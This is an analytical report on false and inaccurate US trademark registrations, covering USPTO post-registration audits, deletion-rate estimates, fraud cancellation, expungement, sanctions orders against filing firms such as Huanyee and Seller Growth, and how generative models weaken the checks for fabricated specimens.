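GAO multiplied the 2021 deletion rate of 49.5% by the 2.8 million registrations then active to get 1.39 million, which it reports as "more than 1 million" registrations that may include false or inaccurate claims. USPTO officials believe that the audited registrations are representative of the whole register. The sampling error is only about two percentage points either way, so the estimate's accuracy depends mainly on whether the officials are right and whether a deletion indicates a false or inaccurate claim.

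Owners who did not reply have a limited effect on the estimate, because about 87% answered the first letter between fiscal years 2018 and 2022. If all the others had been selling everything on their lists, about 43% of registrations would include an unused item. If each of them had an unused item, the share would be about 56%. Applied to the full register, those rates give 1.2 million to 1.6 million registrations.

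The eligibility rules are a bigger problem. The audits exclude registrations with short lists, which have less room for overclaiming. A registration for one product can still be wrong, but its owner has at least had to send a specimen for that product. In the extreme case where all ineligible registrations were accurate, the number of inaccurate registrations would exceed a million only if eligible ones made up at least 72% of the register. If eligible registrations made up half of the register, and 20% of the others were inaccurate, the total would be about 970,000. GAO does not report what share of the register is eligible, so nobody outside the USPTO can say which of these cases is closer to the truth.

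The audit also excludes entries less than five years old, and an estimate based on audited entries could be too high or too low for them. Some belong to businesses that have already closed, or to sellers who never started selling. The USPTO will cancel many of those when no maintenance filing arrives.

The audit also misses some overclaiming in the registrations it does cover. If the T-shirt firm sells everything on its list except hats, and the examiner picks two of the three remaining items at random, the examiner has a one in three chance of missing hats. With twenty goods on the list and one unused, the chance of missing the unused one is about 89%. The deletion rate would also exclude any false claim backed by fabricated evidence that the examiner accepted.

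On the other hand, some owners cannot find acceptable proof for goods they really sell, so they delete them. Nobody knows how many. If one deletion case in ten involved only such goods, the 49.5% would fall to about 45%.

About a million therefore seems a reasonable guess for the number of registrations with at least one unused item, though GAO's "more than" is less certain than the arithmetic makes it look. These registrations are not necessarily fraudulent, since an owner who deletes hats from a registration may have sold them until last year, or may have copied the list from a foreign registration. After the deletion, the registration still protects the name for T-shirts, so another clothing company that wants a similar name is probably no better off.

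### The later figure of 37%

In slides from March 2026, the USPTO reported 3,527 audited registrations with deletions (37%) and 902 cancelled registrations. The cancellations are counted from October 2023, the start of fiscal year 2024, and the deletions presumably cover the same period. The 37% looks like a large improvement on the 49.5% in 2021.

The USPTO did not state what the 37% is a share of. Dividing 3,527 by 0.37 gives about 9,500 audits, which could be all the audits begun in the period or only the answered ones. The office's other totals help a little. By September 2025 it had sent 35,942 first audit letters, according to USPTO's *Post registration audit program statistics*, or 8,933 more than GAO had counted 27 months earlier. At that pace it would have begun about 9,900 audits in the 30 months to March 2026, and owners would have answered about 8,600 of them. The implied 9,500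 is closer to the total for all audits. (The Trademark Public Advisory Committee's *TPAC Annual Report 2024* (2024), from a body that advises the USPTO, gives 4,723 audits for fiscal year 2024, which fits. It also puts the annual number since 2017 at over 10,000, about twice what GAO's table shows.)

If the 37% does refer to all audits, the comparable earlier figure is GAO's 40% (10,919 deletions out of 27,009 audits), which is close. Alternatively, the 902 cancellations can serve as a rough count of owners who did not respond. Excluding them from the 9,500 raises the later rate to about 41%, calculated in a way more similar to the 49.5%.

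Unfinished audits probably lower the figure as well. Between June 2023 and September 2025, the running total of cancelled registrations rose by 1,589, yet the slides show only 902 since October 2023. The most likely explanation is that the slides count only audits begun since that date, many of which would still have been open. GAO avoided this distortion by dropping the last two years of data.

The running totals are another check. Between the programme's start and September 2025, 47.59% of registrations "with a response" lost goods, services or classes. If that is a share of answered audits, and 87% of owners continued to answer, the rate for audits begun after June 2021 was about 43%.

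The deletion rate has therefore probably kept falling, to the low forties. The 37% is not comparable with the 49.5%, and most of the apparent drop since 2021 may come from how the USPTO counted. Registrations made through the treaty routes still have much higher deletion rates in the running totals, at 64% for those based on a foreign registration and 67% for those under the Madrid Protocol, against 43% for those based on existing use.

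The 37% may have another flaw, because by then the USPTO had stopped choosing every audit at random.

### Random and directed audits

The USPTO selects eligible registrations by chance for random audits, whereas it selects a registration for a directed audit because something in the file looks suspicious. Several trademark attorneys told GAO they would like the office to target its audits this way. Officials said they had considered it but lacked the resources.

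The USPTO began directed audits on 28 October 2024. *Changes in Post-Registration Audit Selection for Affidavits or Declarations of Use* (2024) explains that the 2017 rule had always allowed them, but the office had told the public it would choose registrations at random. The main triggers are a specimen that appears digitally altered and a printout from a specimen farm. The notice lists common features of specimen farms, such as missing contact details, placeholder text, the same description on several products, and goods that nobody can buy or have shipped to the United States.

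A directed audit can be based on a suspicious specimen that an examiner accepted years earlier, which gives the office a second chance to catch a fabrication it missed. The examiner can also demand proof for every listed item at once. A filer who can fake evidence for two items might struggle to fake it for thirty, though a generative model would probably make this easier. An honest seller who once submitted a retouched photograph could face the same demand.

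For a given number of letters, directed audits should remove more fabricated entries than random audits, but results are still scarce. A USPTO official said in October 2025 that the office could now audit cases "where we think that there's a scam involved," according to GleanMark's *How the USPTO Fights Trademark Fraud* (2026), which adds that the office was still compiling the results. The published audit totals do not separate directed audits from random ones.

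The deletion rate from directed audits could not replace the rate from random ones. A directed rate of 80% would show that the office's warning signs are good, but not how many of the other registrations should be deleted, and if the office changed its signs, the rate would change even if the register did not. Directed audits also find only the kinds of fabrication that somebody already suspects. If a new scheme produces clean images from ordinary accounts, its entries will not trigger a directed audit, but a random audit has some chance of reaching them.

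### How many random audits are enough

Suppose the USPTO has staff for 5,000 audits a year, about what it managed in each full year from 2019 to 2022. If it chooses *n* of them at random and finds a deletion rate *p*, the margin of error at the usual 95% level is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

With a rate near 50% and 400 random audits, the margin is 4.9 percentage points either way. The chance that the sample includes at least one entry from a scheme that accounts for a share *s* of eligible registrations is

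1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ.

If the scheme accounts for 1% of them, the chance is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or about 98%.

| Random audits | Margin of error (points) | Chance of including a 1% scheme | Chance of including a 0.1% scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.8 | 63% | 10% |
| 400 | 4.9 | 98% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 3.1 | over 99.9% | 63% |
| 5,000 | 1.4 | over 99.9% | 99% |

The office can then direct the other 4,600 audits at suspicious files. If a directed audit removes a fabricated registration 60% of the time and a random one 10% of the time (both figures are invented), 5,000 directed audits would remove 3,000 such entries. With 400 random and 4,600 directed audits, the office would remove 2,800. Losing 200 removals, about 7%, seems worthwhile for knowing the overall rate and having a good chance of finding a large new scheme.

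The 98% is the chance of drawing at least one entry from the scheme, and the examiner still has to notice that something is wrong. If examiners catch half of the scheme's entries, the chance of at least one catch falls to about 87%. One catch may also look like an ordinary overclaim. The office would be more likely to spot a pattern if it saw three or more cases, and the chance of drawing that many in 400 audits is about 76%. Small schemes are likely to escape, even though a scheme with a 0.1% share of a register of 2.8 million still has about 2,800 entries.

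Four hundred audits would also be too few for some of the present programme's purposes. The deletion rate fell by 1.7 to 3.1 points each year from 2018 to 2021, and two yearly samples of 400 could not reliably show a difference smaller than about 7 points. To detect a 3-point change between years, the office would need about 2,100 random audits each year. It would also need a larger sample to follow the Madrid registrations separately, since 400 random audits might include only 60 or 70 of them.

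The right sample size therefore depends on what the office wants to learn. Four hundred entries are enough to make a rough estimate and watch for large schemes, but the office would need around 2,000 to tell whether policy is working from one year to the next. In either case, it would have to publish the results from the random sample separately.

### Do audits change the behaviour of other owners?

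Audits cannot clean the register by themselves. The USPTO took more than five and a half years to complete the 13,958 audits that changed an entry, or about 2,500 a year. At that pace, it would need about 400 years to reach a million registrations. Any large effect of the programme must come from owners who correct their lists because they might be audited.

The financial threat is modest. Leydig, a law firm, says the USPTO audits about 10% of maintenance filings. The T-shirt firm that sells no hats would then face a one in ten chance of an audit and, if audited, a two in three chance that the examiner asks about hats. With a $250 fee, its expected cost is about $17. Its chance of an audit is probably somewhat higher than 10%, since Leydig's figure seems to include ineligible filings. Legal fees would add to the cost, and several attorneys told GAO that clients resent such costs after paying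 for a renewal. For someone who fabricated the evidence, the audit raises *d*, the chance of detection in the false filer's inequality, but only if that person still wants the entry after five years.

Attorneys' advice may warn owners more effectively than the fee does. Several attorneys told GAO that the audits help them persuade clients, especially foreign ones, to claim only what they sell or truly intend to sell. Such advice could reach many owners, since US attorneys represented 83% of those who responded to audits, according to the USPTO's running totals.

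USPTO officials could not tell GAO whether owners delete unused goods in advance. They wanted to count the owners who do, but their data systems could not capture the information, so they could not determine how effective the audits had been overall. The falling deletion rate is consistent with deterrence but also with better applications a decade earlier, and part of the fall came from the changing mix of registrations.

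*Monitoring Corruption* (2007) reports an experiment that could separate these explanations, which the economist Benjamin Olken ran on road building in Indonesia. More than 600 villages were about to build roads with public money, and government auditors would normally have checked about 4% of the projects. Olken chose some of the villages at random, and officials there learned before building started that an audit was certain. After the roads were finished, engineers dug samples out of them to estimate the materials used, and the research team collected local prices and wages. Olken used this information to estimate each road's cost independently, then compared the estimate with the amount the village had reported spending.

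In villages where an audit was not certain, roughly 28% of the reported spending was missing. Making an audit certain reduced this share by about eight percentage points, while encouraging villagers to monitor the projects had little effect on average. Villages were randomly assigned to face a certain audit, so the difference is good evidence that the prospect of an audit deters cheating. But the missing share was still more than two-thirds as large when officials knew that auditors would come. The audits also led officials to give more project jobs to their relatives, so some of the abuse may have taken another form.

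Audits probably have a smaller effect on trademark owners than on the officials in Olken's study. Those officials knew they would be audited, while a US trademark owner has roughly a one in ten chance of an audit and may not know that the programme exists. Olken's auditors could also visit the road, whereas an audit examiner mostly sees what the owner sends. But many trademark owners overclaim out of habit and gain little from it, so a mild threat might be enough to stop them.

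The USPTO could run a similar test at low cost. It could draw two random groups of owners whose maintenance filings are due, tell one group in writing that it will audit all of their filings, and compare how many goods each group deletes beforehand. The office already audits about 5,000 registrations a year, so a group of 1,000 would take a fifth of that capacity. The analytics platform it finished in March 2025 may make counting the deletions easier.

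### Honest owners who lose goods they sell

Several of the trademark attorneys whom GAO interviewed thought the audits were very burdensome for legitimate owners. Some said that the USPTO reviews evidence more strictly in an audit than in the original application. It also asks for more evidence, and the examiner, not the owner, chooses which items the evidence must cover. One attorney had deleted goods that clients were still selling because the clients could not produce acceptable proof and did not want to spend more money trying.

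Losing goods from a registration can be serious for a small firm. It cannot restore them, so it would have to file a new application, pay a new fee and accept a later priority date. It would still have the limited rights that US law gives to unregistered marks. Owners who keep poor records or have no lawyer are probably the most likely to lose goods this way, and neither is a sign of dishonesty.

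There is still a good case for strict proof. The owner has just declared that the mark is in use on every item listed. A business that sells hats under its name will normally have a label, tag or web page that shows it, and it has at least six months to find one. It can also correct poor evidence after the first and second letters. A looser standard would also help fabricators, who can usually supply whatever document the office accepts. When the USPTO moved against two large filers in 2022, the false claims of use involved falsified invoices and mocked-up online shops.

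The office could reduce the harm to honest owners without accepting weaker evidence. An owner whose hats are sold in a shop could invite the examiner to check the shop's website, which the owner does not control. The office could also tell owners at registration to keep one dated photograph of each item, which would take a few minutes a year. Now, an owner may first learn that it needs proof for its belts when the audit letter arrives, five years or more after it claimed them.

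## Removing false entries and punishing those who filed them

Audits rely on evidence from the owner and cover one registration at a time. There are three other ways to remove a false entry, and they differ mainly in what has to be proved.

| Route | What somebody must prove | Who can start it | What the owner loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation for fraud | A false statement that mattered, made with intent to deceive, to obtain or keep the registration | Anyone who expects the registration to harm them | The registration |
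| Expungement or reexamination | The owner never used the mark on the goods, or did not use it by the required date | Anyone, or the Director of the USPTO | The unused goods or services |
| Sanctions order | A breach of the filing rules, such as a signature that someone else entered | The USPTO | The application and, since 2025, sometimes the registration |

### Cancellation for fraud

Anyone who believes that a trademark registration harms them can ask the Trademark Trial and Appeal Board to cancel it. The law rules out many objections once a registration is five years old, but a petitioner can argue at any time that the owner obtained it by fraud. The test comes from *In re Bose* (2009), a decision of the Federal Circuit, which hears appeals from the Board. As quoted in the same court's *Great Concepts, LLC v. Chutter, Inc* (2023), fraud occurs when an applicant "knowingly makes false,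 material representations of fact". A statement is material if it matters to the trademark office's decision.

Suppose the T-shirt firm falsely claimed to have sold hats. The claim was material because the USPTO would not have registered the name for hats without it. But if the owner honestly thought that planning to sell hats was enough, there was no fraud. A competitor can seldom show what the owner was thinking. In *TTAB*, the law firm Loeb & Loeb calls the burden of proof extremely high.

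In 2021 the Board tried to make intent easier to prove, in a dispute between two restaurant owners. Great Concepts had registered DANTANNA'S for a steak and seafood restaurant in 2005. Five years later its lawyer applied for "incontestable" status, which makes a registration harder to attack, and declared that no legal proceedings over the mark were pending, although two were. Chutter, which owned the restaurant Dan Tana's in Los Angeles, asked the Board to cancel the registration. The lawyer testified that he had not read the declaration closely enough to notice the false statement.

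The Board held that signing a declaration without reading it showed reckless disregard for the truth, and that such disregard counts as intent to deceive. It reasoned that the USPTO receives far too many declarations to investigate each one. This seems right for a register that relies on sworn statements, since otherwise owners could protect themselves by not reading what they sign.

The Federal Circuit reversed the decision in October 2023, on a different ground. The statute lets the Board cancel a mark whose "registration was obtained fraudulently", but the lawyer's false statement had obtained only incontestable status for a mark already on the register. The majority noted that Congress had provided a specific remedy for that lie, the loss of the status. Judge Reyna dissented, arguing that the ruling let owners gain a lot by lying at that stage, with almost no risk. The majority replied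 that the Board could still sanction the lawyer, and that anyone who signs a false declaration might face prosecution.

The ruling has little effect on false specimens. The court accepted that fraud in a renewal or maintenance filing can still lead to cancellation, because the owner needs those filings to keep the registration. It did not decide whether the lawyer had committed fraud, so it left open whether recklessness is enough for fraud. The USPTO was still citing the Board's answer to that question in 2025.

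Fabrication is easier to prove than overclaiming, since someone who pastes a logo onto a stock photograph can hardly claim to have misunderstood the rules. But the owner can still blame an agent, and the petitioner must fight each case separately. Courts can also narrow a claim before trial. *Magistrate Judge Allows Two Narrow Fraud Theories to Proceed* (Mount, 2026) reports that in July 2026 a professional trumpet player challenging Apple's registration for entertainment services won permission to add two narrow theories of fraud to his complaint. He has not yet proved either.

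### Expungement and reexamination

Congress created two simpler procedures in the Trademark Modernization Act of 2020, which took effect in December 2021. Expungement removes goods or services from a registration if the owner never used the mark on them. Reexamination removes those on which the owner was not using the mark by the required date, normally the filing date for an application based on use. Neither procedure depends on the owner's intent, so both also work against honest overclaiming.

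The petitioner must supply enough evidence at the outset to make the claim credible on its face. According to GAO, the USPTO expects this to include searches of several shopping sites or specialist retailers and of the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. If the search is not thorough enough, the office will not open a case. If it does open one, the owner has three months to reply, and the petitioner takes no further part.

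Petitioners can stay anonymous, so the owner cannot easily retaliate by attacking one of their marks, but petitioners cannot withdraw a petition or settle. A petition to the Board for non-use needs no evidence at the start, and the Board can rule for the petitioner by default if the owner ignores it for 40 days and then for another 30. Attorneys told GAO that they often choose the Board when they expect no answer. They can frequently guess which owners will not respond, which suggests that many false entries have nobody prepared to defend them.

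At first few people used the new procedures. By 27 June 2023 the USPTO had counted 476 cases, 148 begun by its Director and 328 by outsiders. These cases removed 2,615 goods and services from registrations, about three-quarters of them through reexamination.

The office has since greatly expanded its own use of these proceedings. The number of goods and services canceled had passed 100,000 by the end of September 2026, more than doubling in just over a year, according to USPTO's *Celebrating 100k unused goods and services canceled from trademark registrations* (2026). The Director began most of the cases, and most concerned registrations linked to specimen farms. Evidence that one website is a fake shop can support action against every registration that relied on that site, so the office's cost per case is probably much lower than an outsider's.

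The 100,000 are individual listed items, and one registration can contain dozens. The first 476 cases removed an average of between five and six items each. At that rate, 100,000 items would come from about 18,000 registrations, but specimen-farm registrations could easily have longer or shorter lists. Both figures are small compared with the million or so registrations that may include an unused item.

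An owner who loses can appeal to the Board under the U.S. Code, and one who replies with convincing false evidence might keep the entry. The procedures impose no penalty on the filer beyond the loss of the entry. In the false filer's inequality, they raise *d*, the chance of detection, but leave the penalty *S* at zero.

### Breaking the filing rules

To issue a sanctions order, the USPTO has to prove that somebody broke its rules, but not that a mark is out of use or that anyone meant to deceive. Anyone who submits a trademark document certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its factual claims have evidence behind them and that it serves no improper purpose. The person named as signing must also enter the signature personally, so a paralegal may not type a lawyer's name, even with permission. Since August 2019, applicants based abroad have also needed a US-licensed attorney.

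The office can often prove these breaches from its own records. Filing times and internet addresses may show that someone else typed a signature, whereas an investigator trying to show that nobody sells a hat under a certain name must search shops that the office does not control. The filing records do not depend on the specimen, so the office can use them even when the photograph is flawless.

Huanyee, a Shenzhen filing firm, and its executive director, Yusha Zhang, had taken part in more than 15,000 trademark matters, according to the USPTO's *Final Order for Sanctions* of December 2021. The firm's accounts submitted forms within minutes or seconds of each other, supposedly signed by people in different regions. Some forms carried the signatures of a lawyer in the United States and a client in China, apparently entered at the same time, when the United States had suspended almost all travel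 from China by non-citizens. The firm also gave false American addresses in more than 4,500 filings to avoid needing a US attorney. When examiners questioned a commercial mailbox in California, the firm often switched to one in Colorado.

The USPTO began with a show cause order, a notice that proposes sanctions and invites the filer to argue against them. Huanyee demanded a hearing before an administrative law judge. The law requires the USPTO to offer a hearing before it suspends or excludes a recognised practitioner, but the office replied that nobody at Huanyee had ever been one, so written notice and a reasonable chance to respond were enough. A licensed attorney therefore has more procedural protection than a firm that never had a licence.

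Huanyee also said it had not known the signature rules. The USPTO answered that a breach need not be wilful to deserve sanctions, though it found that this one was. The firm had filed thousands of forms, all of which displayed the rules and warnings.

In January 2022 the USPTO sanctioned a Pakistani company over more than 5,500 trademark applications and registrations. GAO reports that the company posed as dozens of American businesses offering cheap trademark filings. It falsified its clients' signatures, diverted the office's messages to itself and sent clients threatening letters under the USPTO's seal. The order was not based on false claims of use. GAO found in 2024 that the office had never issued a large final order that relied on such claims, although it had cited them in two show cause orders in 2022 that together covered more than 7,500 filings.

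The USPTO's *Final Order for Sanctions* against Stelcore, an Indian firm, sets out the signature rule most fully. The USPTO issued the order in June 2025 and made it citable as precedent. At least ten applications from clients in scattered places had come from one internet address. Stelcore said the clients had signed in its offices. The USPTO pointed out that one client would have had to travel from Mumbai to Chennai, Delhi, Jaipur and Bengaluru to sign papers for a single application.

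Stelcore admitted typing a US attorney's signature but denied bad faith, saying that it thought it had permission and that the attorney had stopped answering. It asked to correct the signatures. The USPTO held that intent does not determine whether someone has broken the rules, and that it can accept a correction only if the defect is minor and the filer took reasonable care. Someone who forges a signature to hide who is filing fails both conditions.

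In 2023 a federal district court in North Carolina called an improperly entered signature a "technical error". The USPTO disagrees and notes that the court distinguished that case from organised abuse.

### Seller Growth and the reopening of registrations

The largest case, against Seller Growth, took almost three years. Seller Growth was a group of Shenzhen companies that handled US filings for Chinese businesses. In September 2022 the USPTO issued a show cause order that put more than 13,000 marks at risk, according to the National Law Review, and alleged that the group had entered the signatures of at least three US attorneys. Seller Growth told its customers in a statement that this was a routine review and would not affect them, and threatened legal action against anyone spreading rumours. China IP Law Update's *USPTO Show Cause Order to Cancel More Than 40,000 China-Originated Trademark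 Registrations* reproduces the statement.

The USPTO issued a second show cause order in November 2023. In February 2025 it issued a third, with a notice that it might withdraw its decisions on about 42,000 registrations, and gave the parties 30 days to respond. It reopened those decisions on 28 July and made its final order on 6 August. In total it ended more than 52,000 applications and registrations. The other 10,000 or so were presumably mostly applications that were still pending. Mireles (2025) notes in *Decluttering the US Trademark Register from Fraudulent Filings* that the order bars Seller Growth from filing for itself as well as for others. Huanyee could still apply for its own marks through a US attorney.

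Before this case, the USPTO had no efficient way to remove registrations through sanctions. It terminated Huanyee's pending applications, but on existing registrations it only recorded the order and warned that the order's findings might affect their validity. In June 2025, USPTO staff told the public that earlier orders had marked such registrations "sanctioned" and left them on the register. They would still have been obstacles for a business searching for an available name.

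The USPTO's *Administrative sanctions process* describes a new procedure in which the office first proposes to reopen its decision to register the mark and invites the owner to respond. It may then withdraw the decision, which returns the mark to pending status. The office already claimed the power to terminate pending applications, so it can now terminate this one.

The USPTO bases its sanctions on the statute that makes its Director responsible for managing the office and registering marks, and on a regulation that permits sanctions after notice and a chance to respond. In the Seller Growth notice, it justified reopening by stating that its decisions "were premised on false representations and assumptions."

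An owner could object that reopening a registration amounts to cancelling it. The trademark statute lists the grounds on which the Board may cancel a registration, and in *Great Concepts* the Federal Circuit refused to add one that Congress had left out, despite nearly fifty years of contrary practice. It also declined to approve cancellation on a basis outside the statute. The court might be just as wary of a reopening power that no statute expressly grants.

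The USPTO can reasonably distinguish *Great Concepts* because that case concerned a properly obtained registration and a lie told years later, while Seller Growth's false signatures came before the decisions to register. The court also said it was not defining all the remedies for fraud. The USPTO's argument seems strongest for recent registrations with false specimens and is weaker for old ones whose owners have sold the goods throughout. Some of the reopened files dated back to 2010.

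No court appears to have ruled on the procedure, and no one appears to have challenged it. An owner who did could cite a June 2024 decision about a renewal that Bacardi considered unlawful. The Fourth Circuit (2024) held that the trademark statute does not prevent a suit under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law under which courts review agency actions. A lawsuit would cost most owners far more than a new application, which may be why no one seems to have sued.

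The orders since then have been smaller. In May, the USPTO announced that it had issued 11 orders in six months, aimed at removing about 10,500 applications and registrations, a fifth of the Seller Growth total (*Fighting fraud*, 2026). Some orders concerned firms that impersonated the USPTO or invented fees. The office has not published a later total.

### Clients who did not know

The Seller Growth figure counts filings the group handled, and the number of false claims of use may be very different. The law firm Buchanan reports that the USPTO found false specimens in at least 2,500 applications, about 5% of the total. The office may have missed others, because it did not need to check every specimen once it had shown that it could trust nothing the group submitted. But the published findings do not show that the owners of the other 49,500 entries had stopped selling their goods or had never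 sold them. The office said the removals helped the register reflect marks actually in use, which is probably true of only some of them.

Some clients must have known or guessed what they were paying for, while others presumably sold real goods and thought they had hired a competent agent. The USPTO treats both groups alike. In the Huanyee order, it attributed the firm's conduct to its clients, citing the principle that people generally answer for the acts of the lawyers they choose. That principle is harder to apply here, because these clients had hired firms that had no right to act as lawyers, and some may have believed that an American attorney was handling their case.

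A client who learns of the problem in time can respond to the show cause order or the notice of reopening. After a final order, the client can petition the Director, but usually has to prove that the USPTO included the file by mistake. In the Huanyee case, that meant showing that the firm had made no submissions in the file. Proof that the client really sells the goods is not enough.

Otherwise the client can file again, with a new filing date. If the T-shirt firm had applied through such an agent in 2018 and lost its registration in August 2025, a rival that applied for a similar name in 2023 would now be ahead of it. The firm might still win by proving that it used the name first, but it would have to pay for that dispute. The Shenzhen Intellectual Property Protection Center, which advised affected companies in February 2025, warned that the USPTO might also examine repeat applications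 more strictly and more slowly.

Clients may not hear about the case in time. The USPTO sends notices to the email addresses on file, and a dishonest agent may control them, as the Pakistani company did. Seller Growth had also told its clients that there was nothing to worry about.

The office makes one exception, for applications that reach it through the Madrid Protocol. It generally does not terminate these because it is still too slow at processing the notices that the treaty requires. The exception does not help honest clients who applied directly.

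A kinder policy would give each client a few months to submit a new, properly signed declaration and a fresh specimen, and let those who proved use keep their original date. However, the office might have to examine tens of thousands of files again, some with new fabricated evidence, and clients would have less reason to avoid suspiciously cheap agents. A fee could cover the cost of re-examination. The weaker incentive seems less serious where the client had no realistic way to discover the forgery, though proving that would take work.

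### Would fines deter false filers?

The base example of the false filer's inequality had a $1,000 entry, a $350 fee, a $50 fabrication cost and a break-even chance of detection of 60%. With a penalty *S* of $2,000, the break-even chance is

(1,000 − 350 − 50) / (1,000 + 2,000) = 20%.

The office could reach the same 20% without a penalty by raising the fee from $350 to $750, but honest applicants would pay most of the increase. Only filers the office catches pay a fine, although some of them will be innocent.

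Fines also have to grow quickly as detection gets worse. For false filing to lose money on average, the penalty must exceed

(*V* − *f* − *c*) / *d* − *V*.

In the example, a 40% chance of detection requires a penalty above $500, and a 10% chance requires one above $5,000. The office would also have to collect the money. If it collected a $2,000 fine from only one offender in ten, the expected penalty would be $200 and the break-even chance of detection would rise back to 50%. Many of these filers are abroad, so collection may be the harder problem.

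The USPTO can currently impose fines in some patent cases but not in trademark cases. According to WilmerHale's *USPTO News* (2025), the office announced in July 2025 that it would require applicants who falsely claim to be small or "micro" entities, which pay lower patent fees, to show why it should not fine them. A similar power over trademarks would at least work against filers with American assets.

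Even without fines, sanctions can seriously harm a large operation, since one order can end everything it has filed. If each false filing had a 1% chance of starting an investigation that exposes the whole account, an account with 10 filings would have about a 10% chance of exposure, and one with 100 filings about 63%. This raises *d* much more for bulk filers than for someone with one false application. It also gives bulk filers a reason to spread their filings over many accounts, which the USPTO's identity checks are meant to make harder.

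When false entries are removed, the loss falls mainly on the filing firm's clients. The firm has usually collected its charges long before an order arrives, so it loses only future business, and may not lose even that if it can return under another name.

### Discipline and prosecution

American attorneys are the most exposed to punishment because they can lose their licences. Officials told GAO that the USPTO's Office of Enrollment and Discipline has disciplined attorneys who contracted with foreign firms to file hundreds or thousands of applications without proper review. In one such proceeding, a New York trademark attorney accepted discipline by agreement. USPTO's *Final Order* in that case, D2024-19, cites the rule that foreign applicants need US counsel.

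The disciplinary office has also begun to deal with AI fabrications. *USPTO Issues Its First AI-Predicated Discipline Order Involving Hallucinated Cites* (Nikolaidis, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the office publicly reprimanded a California patent attorney over a chart with AI-generated citations to passages that did not exist in the patent's own record. A reprimand damages a lawyer's reputation, but it is much milder than suspension or exclusion.

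Discipline fails if no real person is using the name on a filing. Leydig (2025) describes a case, first reported in 2022, in which an attorney listed on more than 8,000 applications and registrations appeared to make over 300 submissions after his death. Another attorney, listed on more than 2,500, could not be traced in Illinois, where he supposedly practised.

Everyone else faces only the threat of prosecution, which in the United States depends on the Justice Department. Foreign authorities may be better placed to act. By the time of GAO's report, Pakistan's Federal Investigation Agency was conducting a criminal fraud investigation into the company sanctioned in 2022.

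In 2024 the USPTO could not tell GAO whether its sanctions deterred anyone, because its data systems could not measure the effect. The later totals do not answer the question, since a rise in removals could reflect more fraud or more investigators. The analytics platform that the office finished in 2025 might allow a better test. Staff could record the addresses, payment cards and filing habits linked to a sanctioned firm, then count how many new applications share them in the following year. A drop would suggest that the sanctions had worked, but the office would also need to check that the firm had not changed its habits.

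## Which checks generative models weaken

Most of the signs trademark examiners look for are mistakes people make when they forge proof by hand. Generative models make fewer of those mistakes, so the signs are now less effective for detecting forgeries. Checks based on the USPTO's own filing records or on what shops sell have weakened much less.

### Visible edits

The USPTO issued its list of signs in July 2019, before generative models could produce convincing product photographs. The list has more than a dozen entries, according to McKnight and Esquenet (2020), of the law firm Finnegan. Several describe how a pasted logo looks. The area around the mark is pixelated because the logo and the photograph had different resolutions, and the mark seems to float because flat artwork does not curve around a round object such as a flashlight.

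A model that generates the whole picture draws a logo and the product it appears on, such as a flashlight, together and in the same light, so there is no seam between them to find. Early image models often misspelled words, a serious flaw in a picture meant to show a name, but current models usually get short names right. Software may still find subtler traces of generation.

The loss matters because the USPTO's examiners' manual (May 2024 edition) makes refusals depend on visible signs. An examiner who refuses a specimen as altered must explain why it looks altered. A first refusal normally needs no outside evidence because the specimen itself is the evidence. If nothing on the specimen supports a refusal but it still seems suspicious, the examiner may request more information without refusing it, but only in "very limited circumstances". A generated image with no visible flaws therefore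 leaves the examiner with a much weaker response.

The request for information can cover the source of the image, the date the goods first went on sale and proof of sales in the United States. The examiner must accept the specimen if the applicant answers everything satisfactorily and the specimen does not contradict the answers. Most of those answers are text or documents, which a model can also produce.

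### Reused photographs and copied text

Without a generative model, a forger who has no product needs someone else's picture of one, which is why a reverse image search worked on the VANCOL boots. In *Identifying improper specimens*, the notice that opened its mailbox for tips, the USPTO asked for evidence that others were using the same image, or that several files showed one specimen under different marks. Both kinds of evidence depend on a copied image. A generated picture has no original to find, and a filer can submit a different one with each application.

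The loss is smaller than it sounds, because slight changes to an image had already defeated the matching software that the USPTO explored. Examiners can also search for the product instead of the picture. For images that look retouched, the manual suggests looking for the product on the applicant's own website and Amazon. An examiner who finds no boots on sale has good reason to ask about them, though the owner may sell them only at a market stall.

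Copied text is probably the sign of fraud that generative models have weakened most. The USPTO lists placeholder text and one description repeated for several products among the features of a specimen farm. Both save effort, since writing 300 product descriptions by hand takes days, but a language model can write 300 different ones in minutes. Copied text was never a strong sign, because honest shops often copy the manufacturer's wording.

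Generative models also weaken checks on the small print on labels. According to USPTO's *Specimen refusal*, a label or tag that is not attached to goods may be enough if it carries the information usual for that product, such as a net weight, a barcode or a list of contents. The law firm Stites & Harbison notes that the 2019 guide treats packaging without the notices usual in the trade as a possible sign of fabrication. A forger working by hand might leave out a list of contents, but one using a model can add it with no extra effort.

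### Mismatched details and crude invoices

Generative models should do less to weaken checks for mismatches. The manual tells examiners to compare the applicant's description of a specimen with the other facts in the file. A model can write a description that fits its own picture, but many mismatches come from careless bulk work, such as attaching the wrong photograph or leaving a foreign price on a page meant for American buyers, and better pictures do not prevent these mistakes. Two pictures of the same product may also disagree, as the collar labels did in the MAXSOFT application, though models are getting better at drawing one object consistently.

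Invoices are more exposed. Examiners can spot a crude fake by a total that does not add up, or by a template that several supposedly unrelated sellers share. A generative model can avoid both mistakes. The manual also tells applicants to hide buyers' personal information where necessary when they send proof of sales. This protects customers, but often leaves the examiner unable to ask the buyer whether the sale took place. The examiner then has to judge whether the document looks right, and models are good at producing documents that do. A model cannot create a matching entry in the records of the bank or the delivery company.

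### Checks that still work

A registry has other checks, and their exposure depends mostly on who holds the information.

| Check | What it relies on | Effect of generated evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Links between accounts, payments and filing times | The registry's own records | Almost none |
| Signatures that someone else entered | Filing times and internet addresses | Almost none |
| Unlikely lists of goods | The application | Small; a model can suggest a more plausible list |
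| Searches of shopping sites and web archives | Pages that others mostly control | Small; a new fake shop has no old pages in the archive |
| Whether anyone can buy the goods | An order that arrives | None, though the shop may look more convincing |
| Identity and address checks | Documents from the filer | Larger if the registry accepts pictures of documents |
| Audits of existing entries | Proof that the owner selects | Large, unless the examiner looks beyond that proof |

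Varying the pictures submitted from one account does not hide that they share an account. The sanctions against Huanyee and Stelcore relied on signatures and filing records, so better photographs would not have prevented them. The USPTO uses similar evidence for patents, which do not involve specimens of use. Since the start of fiscal year 2025, it has terminated more than 3,800 patent applications for rule violations through its work to identify unauthorized representatives. In April 2026, it ended proceedings in more than 400 applications with one order.

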